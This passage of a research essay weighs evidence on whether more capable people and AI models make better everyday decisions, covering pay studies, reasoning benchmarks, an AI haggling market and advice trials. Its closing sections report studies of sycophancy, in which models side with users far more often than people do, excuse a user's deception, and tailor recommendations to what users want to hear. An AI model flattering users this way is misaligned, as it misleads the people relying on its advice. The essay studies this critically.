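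Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. One possibility is that Swedes who later became rich tried less hard on the test. Another is that the two countries draw the line between wages and income from capital in different places, which matters most for business owners with high incomes. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) gives the second explanation some support. Among more than a million Swedish men, those one standard deviation higher in ability earned about 20% more from work. The link with ability was about three times as strong for income from dividends, interest and sales of assets, which a study of wages alone leaves out.

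A plateau in one country is weak evidence that greater ability stops raising pay among the most able people, since pay rises more steeply with ability in neighbouring Finland and Norway. But even the Finnish and Norwegian results concern pay, which can rise much faster than the quality of the work.

### Small differences, large rewards

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained the superstar effect, in which a few people in some occupations earn vastly more than others who are nearly as good. A singer can sell the same recording to ten people or ten million with little extra effort. If two singers' recordings cost about the same, most listeners will buy the one they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly, so a singer who is almost as good as the best may sell very little.

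A small improvement in one person's decisions is worth more in a larger organisation. A manager whose choices make a company 1% more valuable adds $10,000 to a business worth $1 million, and $1 billion to one worth $100 billion. Large companies will therefore pay very large sums for a slightly better manager, if they can identify one.

Pay can therefore rise steeply at the top even if the work is only slightly better. An AI system that was 1% better than the best manager might be very valuable to a large company without making superhuman decisions. Terviö avoids some of this problem by also ranking men by earnings, so that moving up one percentile counts the same whether it is worth €1,000 or €100,000. Earnings rank still rises all the way up the ability scale, but the steeper rise at the top is less visible than it is in euros.

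Pay can also change when ability doesn't. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm used Swedish records to study the steep rise in finance wages and found that workers' talent had not improved, either on average or at the top. Measuring performance by pay would suggest that bankers had become far better at their jobs.

Investment returns are a closer measure of decision quality. Bastani and colleagues calculated what men earned on each kind of asset from 2005 to 2007. Listed shares returned about 15% a year on average, and men one standard deviation higher in ability earned about 0.8 percentage points more. Ability explained well under 1% of the variation in those returns, as expected when irreducible error is large. Savers can look up the interest rate on bank deposits, but abler men also earned about 0.08 percentage points more on these, where the average return was 1.1%.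 Relative to the average return, that advantage is slightly larger than the one for shares.

### How much better do able people do their jobs?

Supervisors' ratings measure work more directly than pay does, and psychologists have compared them with ability tests in hundreds of workplaces. A 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between ratings and test scores at 0.51, which was the standard figure for two decades. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

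Researchers had observed much smaller correlations, mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, and then corrected them for two problems. The first is noise in supervisors' ratings, and Sackett and colleagues accept the need for that correction. They dispute the correction for the second, range restriction. If a firm hires only the better-scoring half of its applicants, its employees' scores vary only 60% as much as the applicants' scores. As with the most able 1% of the population, the correlation among those employees understates how well the test would predict performance among all the applicants. In this example, the correction raises the correlation by about two-thirds.

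But most of the studies tested existing employees, whom the firm had usually chosen by some other method, such as an interview. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.5 between ability tests and other selection methods. If a firm hires the better half of its applicants using an interview with that correlation, its employees' test scores still vary about 92% as much as the applicants' did, so the right correction is about 9%, not 67%. Earlier reviewers had taken large corrections from the few firms that did select on the test and applied them to all the others. In a review of European studies, for example, correcting for noisy ratings raised the average from 0.29 to 0.40, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.62. Sackett and colleagues make only the first correction, which leaves the average at 0.40.

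More recent studies have found even lower correlations between cognitive ability and job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and reports a corrected correlation of 0.22. With that correlation, the more able of two randomly chosen applicants would do the job better only about 57% of the time, compared with 67% under the old figure of 0.51.

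Cucina and Hayes (2023) argue that the lower figures lead to several paradoxes, and other critics object to leaving out a correction for range restriction altogether. Even if the lower figures are right, they describe applicants, because employers want to know which applicant to hire. People who apply to be surgeons have already passed years of exams, so they differ much less in ability than the public does. The effect of ability on surgery across the whole population must therefore be larger than any correlation among applicants suggests, although it would be unethical to test this directly.

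Schmidt and Hunter's review also supported Gottfredson's argument that ability matters more in complex work, with correlations of 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity and 0.23 for unskilled ones. Sackett and colleagues' 0.31 covers all jobs, so part of the drop from 0.51 may come from including simpler work. If the old correction inflated all three earlier figures by the same proportion, the correlation for the most complex jobs would still be about two and a half times that for the simplest.

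The newest figure fits less easily with that argument. If work has become more complex since the mid-twentieth century, as most people assume, the correlation between ability and performance should have risen, but it appears to have fallen. Supervisors may now give more weight to teamwork, which depends less on ability. Or employers may now fill complex jobs almost entirely with graduates, who differ less in ability than workers did in the 1950s. That would lower the correlation even if ability matters as much as before.

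## Do stronger reasoning models do better outside mathematics and code?

AI models already do mathematics better than anyone alive, so studying them can test the part of Smith's prediction that studies of people can't. Reasoning models are the ones to examine, because they have made very large gains in mathematics.

Developers train a reasoning model by giving a language model many problems whose answers a computer can check. They don't have to show the model how to solve them. The model writes out its working and an answer, usually several times for each problem. A program marks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the kind of working that led to right answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

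When later asked a question, the model again writes out its working before it replies. Longer working uses more computation, and some models let the user choose how much effort to spend. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that the training mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve some of the time. This training needs a way to tell successful attempts from failed ones.

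### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

The gains in mathematics are easy to see on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI. Professors and postdocs wrote its problems as short research projects, and Epoch thought AI might be unable to solve some of them for decades. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason and run programs for up to a million tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word). It then submits one answer, which earns a point only if it is right.

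A mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that scores were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier that July, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). A Google system scored 48% (*AI co-mathematician*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 97.6% in *GPT-6 Astra*, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

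The first and last scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven. Even if no model could have scored on those 19, the original 5% would have been only about 8% of the 31 sound problems, so the correction can't explain the overall rise. It may explain part of the jump after the 48% score, which on the same assumption could have been as high as 77%.

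OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems, which might have given its models an advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI, and only 25% of the others.

### When written-out reasoning helped in 2024

Before reasoning models existed, people got some of the same effect by asking an ordinary model to think step by step. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that had tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%, although there was plenty of room for improvement.

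Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. One set was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from algebra to law. As much as 95% of the improvement on it came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Reasoning helped mainly with carrying out calculations, and models did better still when they set up the problem and left the calculation to ordinary software. It did little for questions such as where on a river you could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. (The answer is a waterfall.)

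This resembles the studies of borrowers, in which mathematical ability helped people avoid mistakes that involved a hidden calculation. But the models in 2024 mostly reasoned because they were instructed to, and few had much training in reasoning well.

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in 15 open models, most of them small. Reasoning raised their accuracy on MMLU by an average of 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 0.9 in law and 3.0 in political science. It can do harm because a model sometimes talks itself out of a right answer. If a model's quick answers are right a share A of the time, then

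gain from reasoning = c(1 − A) − dA

where c is the share of wrong quick answers that reasoning corrects and d is the share of right ones that it spoils. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, A was 0.81, c was 0.38 and d was 0.07, so reasoning added just over one point. At those rates, it would add nothing once quick answers were right 84% of the time. The rates vary from task to task, but the formula shows why reasoning helps so little on a test that a model can nearly pass without it. Reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned, which may be why history and politics gained least.

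Results from one of the 15 models suggest what has changed since 2024. Alibaba trained QwQ 32B specifically to reason, and its final answers in law scored 10.5 points higher than its quick ones, while an ordinary Alibaba model of the same size lost 2.3 points. QwQ's quick answers were slightly worse than the other model's across the whole exam, which left it more to correct, but its final answers were also better. Training in reasoning can therefore help in some subjects that have few equations, though QwQ still lost 1.5 points in political science.

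### Formal logic and ordinary speech

Training on formal problems could also make a model worse at everyday reasoning by teaching it to treat every question as a logic exercise. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested this on four reasoning models and three non-reasoning models, all with publicly downloadable weights. They gave each model 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference, and asked whether statement B follows from statement A.

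For six of the ten patterns, formal logic and ordinary speech lead to different answers. One example is the argument that two plus two is not five, and therefore, if two plus two is five, there is a blue car outside. Classical logic treats "if P, then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false. Here P is "two plus two is five", which is false, so the conditional is true whether or not there is a blue car outside. Logicians call this a vacuous truth. Most people would reject the argument because they expect "if" to mean that the sum and the car are connected.

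The table shows how often the models agreed with the everyday answer. The non-reasoning models wrote out their steps here too, because Ozeki and colleagues asked them to.

| Argument | Formal logic | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and rain wets the ground, so the ground is wet | Valid | Accept | 100% | 100% |
| Two plus two is not five, so if it is five, there is a blue car outside | Valid | Reject | 1.3% | 40.0% |
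| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Valid | Reject | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Invalid | Accept | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Invalid | Accept | 2.5% | 41.7% |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold | Invalid | Reject | 100% | 88.3% |

Reasoning models did at least as well wherever logic and ordinary speech agree, and much worse wherever they differ. In the cake example, which is the closest to daily life, a guest told they may have cake or fruit would ordinarily understand that they can choose either, but in standard logic the permission guarantees only that at least one of them is allowed.

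The reasoning models may have taken "follows" in the strict logical sense, which is a reasonable reading of the question. When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to judge as people naturally would, average agreement with the everyday answer on the six disputed patterns rose from 21% to 63% for reasoning models and from 59% to 73% for non-reasoning models. Two of the models, both called Olmo, came from the same base model, and the reasoning version now agreed more often than the other (75% against 64%). Much of the gap therefore comes from the default interpretation in reasoning models, and a one-sentence instruction removes a good part of it. Even with the instruction, the two OpenAI models in the study agreed with everyday judgement only about half the time.

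These were also far from the strongest models. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems in October. The best system solved nine, while the only one built on an open-weight model solved none. Ozeki and colleagues chose the everyday answers themselves, from standard examples in logic and linguistics, and say the answers still need checking against ordinary people's judgements. Even if all the answers are right, the study tests how models interpret sentences, so a model could fail it and still give good everyday advice, such as which restaurant to choose.

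### Working out what other people believe

Many everyday decisions depend on what someone else thinks or wants. Psychologists call the ability to work this out theory of mind. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three tests of it. HiToM asks about nested beliefs, such as where Emma thinks Owen thinks the pumpkin is. ToMATO asks what the people in a conversation believe or feel, and ToMBench covers a wide range of emotions, desires and intentions. In each cell of this table, the non-reasoning model's score comes first:

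| Test | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Qwen3 32B, reasoning off and on | GPT-4o and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 69.4%, 54.9% | 58.6%, 68.0% | 60.7%, 74.7% |
| ToMATO | 78.2%, 74.9% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 82.2%, 81.7% |
| ToMBench | 76.3%, 80.1% | 75.4%, 77.5% | 79.7%, 81.8% |

Reasoning models did slightly better on ToMBench and slightly worse on ToMATO. Results on HiToM were mixed, and R1's wrong answers there were mostly very long, at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Harder questions take longer to answer, so length alone doesn't show that thinking longer reduced accuracy. To test this, Gong and colleagues varied how much effort o3 spent on the same questions. Its accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. Effort made almost no difference on the other two tests.

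The researchers' settings may partly explain the poor results. Where a model allowed it, they limited each response to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. R1's errors cluster around that length, so some may be answers that were cut off. The limit would also help explain why a small Qwen3 model improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

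Gong and colleagues' results fit poorly with their suggestion that long reasoning helps in mathematics because a model can check its intermediate steps, but leads it to accumulate doubts on social questions. More reasoning effort worsened performance on HiToM, the most formal of their three tests, where anyone who keeps track of who saw what can derive the answer, while reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which has the widest range of social questions.

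De Haan and colleagues report a clearer benefit. They wrote new stories with small changes like those that had once made GPT-3 lose track of what a character believed, and found that reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude, handled the changes more consistently. They think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer without acquiring a new way of understanding minds. That reliability is still valuable to someone who wants advice. Tests of framing effects measure a similar consistency in people, by checking whether they give the same answer when a question is reworded.

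### Professional work

None of these studies tests the best models of late 2026. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, on many kinds of work. The last column of this table gives the share of the remaining headroom that Astra closed, assuming that a perfect score is possible:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
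| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| HealthBench Professional (health questions) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| OpenAI's own design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 5% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |

AutomationBench is the best evidence here against Smith. Astra gained more points on it than on FrontierMath, although it closed a smaller share of the gap to a perfect score. But the work it tests may be closer to following a procedure than to giving advice. The health questions probably require more judgement, and Astra improved on them by less than three points.

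The health score may understate the improvement, because an older model, GPT-5.4, marks the answers and may give too little credit to those better than any it could produce. The results also don't divide neatly into formal and informal work. Software engineering has checkable answers, yet Astra barely improved on DeepSWE. Lee combines many tests in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and finds that Astra sets a record in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Progress depends on what a developer concentrates on, even where a program can mark the answers.

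### Why are the gains uneven?

Some everyday tests are too easy to show any improvement. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 is nearly perfect at commonsense reasoning. In *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the beliefs of characters in stories with 92 to 93% accuracy, however much they reasoned. Formal tasks can also be too easy. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests how well models handle individual characters in text, where answers can be checked exactly. Google's Gemma 4 did equally well with reasoning on or off, because it already got nearly everything right on most tasks.

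In mathematics, researchers solve this problem by writing a harder test. As scores on Tier 4 approached the maximum, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five models on 68 problems that no mathematician had solved, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four models solved none. Harder questions about everyday decisions, such as what to have for lunch, are more difficult to write because someone has to know the better answer.

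Reasoning also fails to help on some hard tests, so easy tests can't be the whole explanation. In *OmniToM*, Gemini scored only about 65 out of 100 at picking out which beliefs a story contains, and reasoning did not raise its score. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave three Claude models and a Qwen model sources that backed their claims with statistics. The models treated sources with impossible statistics almost the same as those with valid ones, whether or not they reasoned first. A calculation could have exposed the impossible figures, but apparently nothing prompted the models to do one. Similarly, nothing prompts people who say the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem to check their answer, and giving them more time doesn't help much.

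Another possibility is that the tasks leave little room to improve. Even a perfect adviser might score not far above 63% on the health questions, because experts may disagree about the right answer or the questions may leave out facts that a doctor would need. Nobody can rule this out without knowing the best possible score. But some of the tasks here clearly did leave room to improve. Scores on AutomationBench more than doubled from one model to the next, and in Ozeki and colleagues' study a short instruction tripled the reasoning models' agreement with everyday judgement.

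The remaining explanation is training. Developers have rewarded models for answers that a program can check, so models have improved most at finding such answers. Ozeki and colleagues attribute their results to this kind of training, and a comparison of the two Olmo models supports that explanation. The two share a base and differ only in their later training. Without special instructions, the reasoning version gave the everyday answer 22.5% of the time on the two patterns that are logically valid but sound wrong, compared with 42.5% for the other version. If this explanation is right, the difference in slopes that Smith noticed comes partly from how developers have trained models so far, and that difference could shrink.

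Developers can also train a model on work that no program can mark. They can pay people to rate its answers, or ask experts to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have another model apply it. In 2022 OpenAI trained a small model using people's ratings, and people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. So on informal work, the right training can matter more than much greater size. But the main test was also people's preferences, so the result doesn't show that following the answers would have led to better decisions.

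The evidence from the newest models is less direct. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", which may account for the jump on AutomationBench. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it graded that training, and Astra differs from its predecessor in many other ways.

Ratings and rubrics are also limited because a rater can reward better advice only if they can tell that it is better, which could take years for a choice of career. Proof checkers don't have this limit, since a simple program can confirm a proof that no human could have found.

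## Does a more capable AI give people better everyday results, and can they tell?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents traded belongings for 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An agent then haggled for each volunteer in the office chat system, and the volunteers could not step in. Each had $100 to spend, and the goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

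Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each volunteer had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People handed over the goods afterwards in only one version, an all-Opus one, and nobody knew which it was until they had filled in a survey. Because the models were assigned at random, the volunteers' bargaining skills or possessions can't explain the differences between the two models' results.

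Opus got better prices than Haiku. On average, it sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Volunteers averaged between five and six deals per market, so the better prices were worth roughly $15 to each person who had Opus.

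Someone else paid most of that $15. If a buyer values a lamp at $30 and its owner would sell it for as little as $10, a sale makes them $20 better off in total, whatever the price. A better negotiator only changes how they split the $20. By Anthropic's estimates, if the buyer and the seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the price changes by just 23 cents.

The extra deals could be a real gain, since each should move an item to someone who wants it more. But the Opus agents may have reached willing buyers before the Haiku agents did. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199. That comparison is rough, because one of those three also used only Opus, but it doesn't suggest that stronger agents increase the total number of deals.

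In a contest such as haggling, a small advantage over the other side earns money even if both sides are already very good. Choosing lunch involves no opponent, so the benefit of a more capable AI in haggling is a poor guide to its benefit in choosing lunch.

### Did the volunteers notice?

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Anthropic also showed them the results of all four markets and asked them to rank what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

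Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, but the sample is too small to show that they couldn't. A split of 17 to 11 could easily occur by chance, but it is also what we would expect if people preferred the Opus result 61% of the time. A test with 28 people would detect a preference of that size only about one time in six. The fairness ratings don't show that people couldn't tell either, because both $38 and $65 may seem fair for an old bicycle.

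The agents also had to decide what to buy, which is closer to Smith's example than haggling is. The rankings are the main evidence on whether Opus chose better things, but they reflect prices as well as goods. One volunteer's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, and although it could not have worked out by reasoning that he already had one, it could have asked him.

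A stronger agent also needs information about how its user weighs price against quality. *PriceBench* (2026) tests language models on this trade-off as booking agents. Among the 23 models whose choices responded to price, it found no relationship between willingness to pay and score on an index of general capability, though with so few models it could have missed a moderate one. More capable models do not seem to converge on one value for a better booking, and there is no reason they should, since travellers don't agree on one either.

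Anthropic's volunteers worked for an AI company and had chosen to take part, so they may have been easier to please than other people. Anthropic also sells the stronger model. Even so, random assignment makes this the best available test of whether a more capable model helps in an everyday task, and it does help the person who has it.

### Advice that people follow and like

Asking for advice often involves no opponent, so a better adviser could leave everyone better off. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) looked for a benefit among 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. They followed high-stakes advice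 about as often as low-stakes advice.

Their well-being was slightly worse than the hobby group's immediately after the conversation, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes on a problem instead of a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared.

The advice may still have helped. The trial compared two kinds of conversation with GPT-4o and had no group that went without one. The hobby group also received suggestions, and about 60% of its members reported following them. Two or three weeks is also a short time for the benefits of a career change to appear, and a questionnaire about mood would miss the benefit of having a doctor look at a suspicious mole.

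GPT-4o had details from an earlier questionnaire about the lives of half the people who discussed a problem with it. Of these people, 78% followed its advice, compared with 74% of the others, and their well-being was slightly higher at the follow-up. Both groups used the same model, so the difference came from the information. However, even the people who got personalised advice did no better than the hobby group.

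In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a single decision about real money. Of their 572 participants, about 420 decided how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it with anyone.

People rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, by about 0.9 of a standard deviation on each measure. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen AI adviser would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human adviser about three times in four. But people donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain those differences.

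There is no correct amount to give to charity, so the similar donations don't count against the AI's advice. Its recommendations are more worrying. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it adjusted to what users said they wanted and suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. That may be right for a question of values. But if a stronger model worked out a better answer to a question of fact and then adjusted it in the same way, the user would never hear the better answer.

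Neither study compares a weaker model with a stronger one, so neither measures how much a more capable model helps. They suggest, though, that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring results. People's impressions can also change while the model stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found it depended more on how long they had been using it than on whether it had any information about them.

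### A newer model with slightly lower marks

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of model in *When AI Gives Advice*. They had GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 answer the same 50 posts from a Reddit forum for people who struggle with self-discipline. Then 161 people who give advice for a living, such as teachers, personal trainers and counsellors, judged the AI replies alongside two of the forum's own replies, without knowing who or what had written them.

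Both models beat the reply that the forum's users had voted best. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 for effectiveness, clarity, support and fit to the person's situation, and the judges were more willing to consult it again. GPT-5 did better on only one of the six questions, which asked whether a reply seemed more concerned with pleasing the person than with being objective. When the judges ranked the replies from best to worst, the two models tied. GPT-4o did better when judges considered the long-term benefit, but the difference could be due to chance.

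GPT-5 scored higher on general benchmarks, so this evidence suggests that a generation of progress did not improve advice about self-discipline. Of the results from the advice studies, this one supports Smith most strongly. Kumar and colleagues similarly conclude that better benchmark scores need not mean better advice.

But the judges only read the advice, and nobody followed it. Kumar and colleagues concede that their "experts" may not be experts. They were workers on a survey website who spent about 21 minutes on the whole task. The judges also seem to have rewarded presentation. In a second study, an AI model edited the forum's best replies and was told to keep the original message. The replies grew from an average of 113 words to 317, and the edited versions then ranked best overall, above edited versions of GPT-4o's replies. If better presentation alone can raise a reply's ranking like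 this, a small gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is weak evidence of which one understood the problem better.

The two models also differ in the style of their replies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability. Many users asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back after GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. The programmer Simon Willison quotes one who accepted that GPT-5 was designed to be better at complex reasoning and code, but relied on the older model for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". To find out whether advice really doesn't improve as capability rises, researchers would need to compare a series of models from several developers.

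### Advice with a standard to judge it by

According to economists' life cycle theory, households should save enough while working to keep their spending fairly steady through unemployment and retirement, and should spread their investments across many companies. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used this theory to judge GPT-5.2's advice. They asked about 1,000 Americans to write requests for advice on spending and investing. Then they simulated the lives of people who sent the model such requests every year from the age of 22 and followed its advice.

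The advice was broadly good. Nearly all the simulated people invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Of the real people who wrote the requests, a third owned no shares, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000.

The advice was cruder in its details. About 31% of the recommended savings rates were multiples of 10%, which suggests a rule of thumb rather than a calculation. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half, even when they had plenty of savings to live on. The recommended savings were also so high that the theory could justify them only for someone who cared more about future spending than present spending.

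Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results from GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, though not the strongest of its generation. A better prompt made more difference. When they replaced the public's requests with one that set out the person's finances in full and told the model to act as a professional adviser, the share of savings rates that were multiples of 10% fell to about 15%. Spending after a job loss also dropped less and recovered sooner. But the model still hardly ever told people to rebalance their investments after share prices moved.

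The public's requests left out a lot. People described their finances in 43 words on average, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. The model had to answer in 200 words or fewer, without asking for the missing facts. In a real conversation it could ask, and a more capable model may ask better questions, so the study could understate the benefit of capability. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), De Silva says newer models can push people in the right direction even when they ask the wrong question, but not all the way.

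For now, the user's knowledge still matters. The simulated people ended up with about 4% less wealth at 60 when their requests came from people who scored low on a test of financial knowledge, and nearly 6% less, or about $100,000, when the requests came from people who had never asked an AI about money. Less wealth is not always a worse outcome, though. Those who had never asked an AI about money ended up with less because the model's advice was to save less, but its advice to almost everyone was to save too much. The gap for financial knowledge came from holding fewer shares, which lowers average returns but also reduces risk.

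The wording of a request can change the advice in ways the user didn't intend. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men wrote about "strategy" and "crypto". The model recommended more shares to the men. About two-thirds of that gap came from what people wrote, and the rest appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the same request.

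A user who asks for stock tips may do worse than one who asks how to invest. Choosing which question to ask is the most important part of the decision, and the user does it before the model answers. *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, by Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, collected daily stock recommendations from several models. The models picked undiversified portfolios, mainly of companies getting a lot of media attention, and there was no reliable sign that the picks earned more than their risk would justify. In the other study, models recommended diversified funds to nearly everyone who asked for a plan.

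### When the better-liked adviser is worse

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can make people like an adviser more while its advice gets worse. Myra Cheng and her colleagues studied it in a 2026 *Science* paper, and Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* summarises the results. They gave 11 language models questions about personal conflicts, including 2,000 based on Reddit posts where other users agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the person asking 49% more often than people did. When one person asked about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

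More than 2,400 people then talked to either a flattering or a non-flattering AI about a conflict. Those who got the flattering one trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. Yet people rated the two kinds of AI equally objective.

Maier and colleagues object that Cheng's human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people like to argue. That could exaggerate the gap between models and people. In their own study, which used ordinary participants as advisers, the AI still endorsed the user's plan far more often, in 87% of conversations compared with 47% for human advisers. The objection also doesn't affect Cheng's experiment on users, which compared one AI with another.

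It is harder to say whether those users got worse advice. The people discussing the Reddit posts were probably wrong to be less willing to apologise, since everyone else thought an apology was due. Others described their own conflicts, which are hard to judge because nobody heard the other side.

If users can't detect flattery, their ratings can rise while the advice stays the same or gets worse. This matters for measuring returns to capability, because developers use ratings both to train models and to compare them. Removing flattery from a model may also lower its ratings while improving its advice. That might partly explain why GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o, although Kumar's judges were reading replies to strangers and so weren't being flattered themselves.

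More intelligence may not stop models from agreeing with users too readily. ChatGPT-5.5, which endorsed 87% of users' plans, is newer than GPT-5. Cheng's team found that a model becomes more critical if it has to begin its reply with "wait a minute", so a weaker model that does this could give better advice about a quarrel than a stronger one that doesn't.

### Do people choose or pay for stronger models?

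Users who can't see that an answer is better have little reason to wait for it or pay for it. They may not learn to see it quickly from experience, even if the AI doesn't flatter them. In the earlier restaurant example, halving an adviser's errors improved the average choice between two restaurants by 0.15 of a standard deviation. A diner who rated every lunch without error would need more than 600 lunches with each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With a hundred restaurants to choose from, the improvement was 0.65 of a standard deviation, and about 26 lunches with each adviser would be enough.

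When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT began automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model, which can take several minutes to answer. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped this for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, and made the faster GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that automatic switching had raised the share of free users who used reasoning from under 1% to 7%, but had apparently reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. The article suggests that most users didn't want to wait.

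The other likely motive was to cut costs, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Either way, the episode is weak evidence that the slower answers were no better, because people may leave over a two-minute wait without comparing the answers. It does suggest that for most of what free users ask, any improvement was too small, or too hard to see, to make up for the delay.

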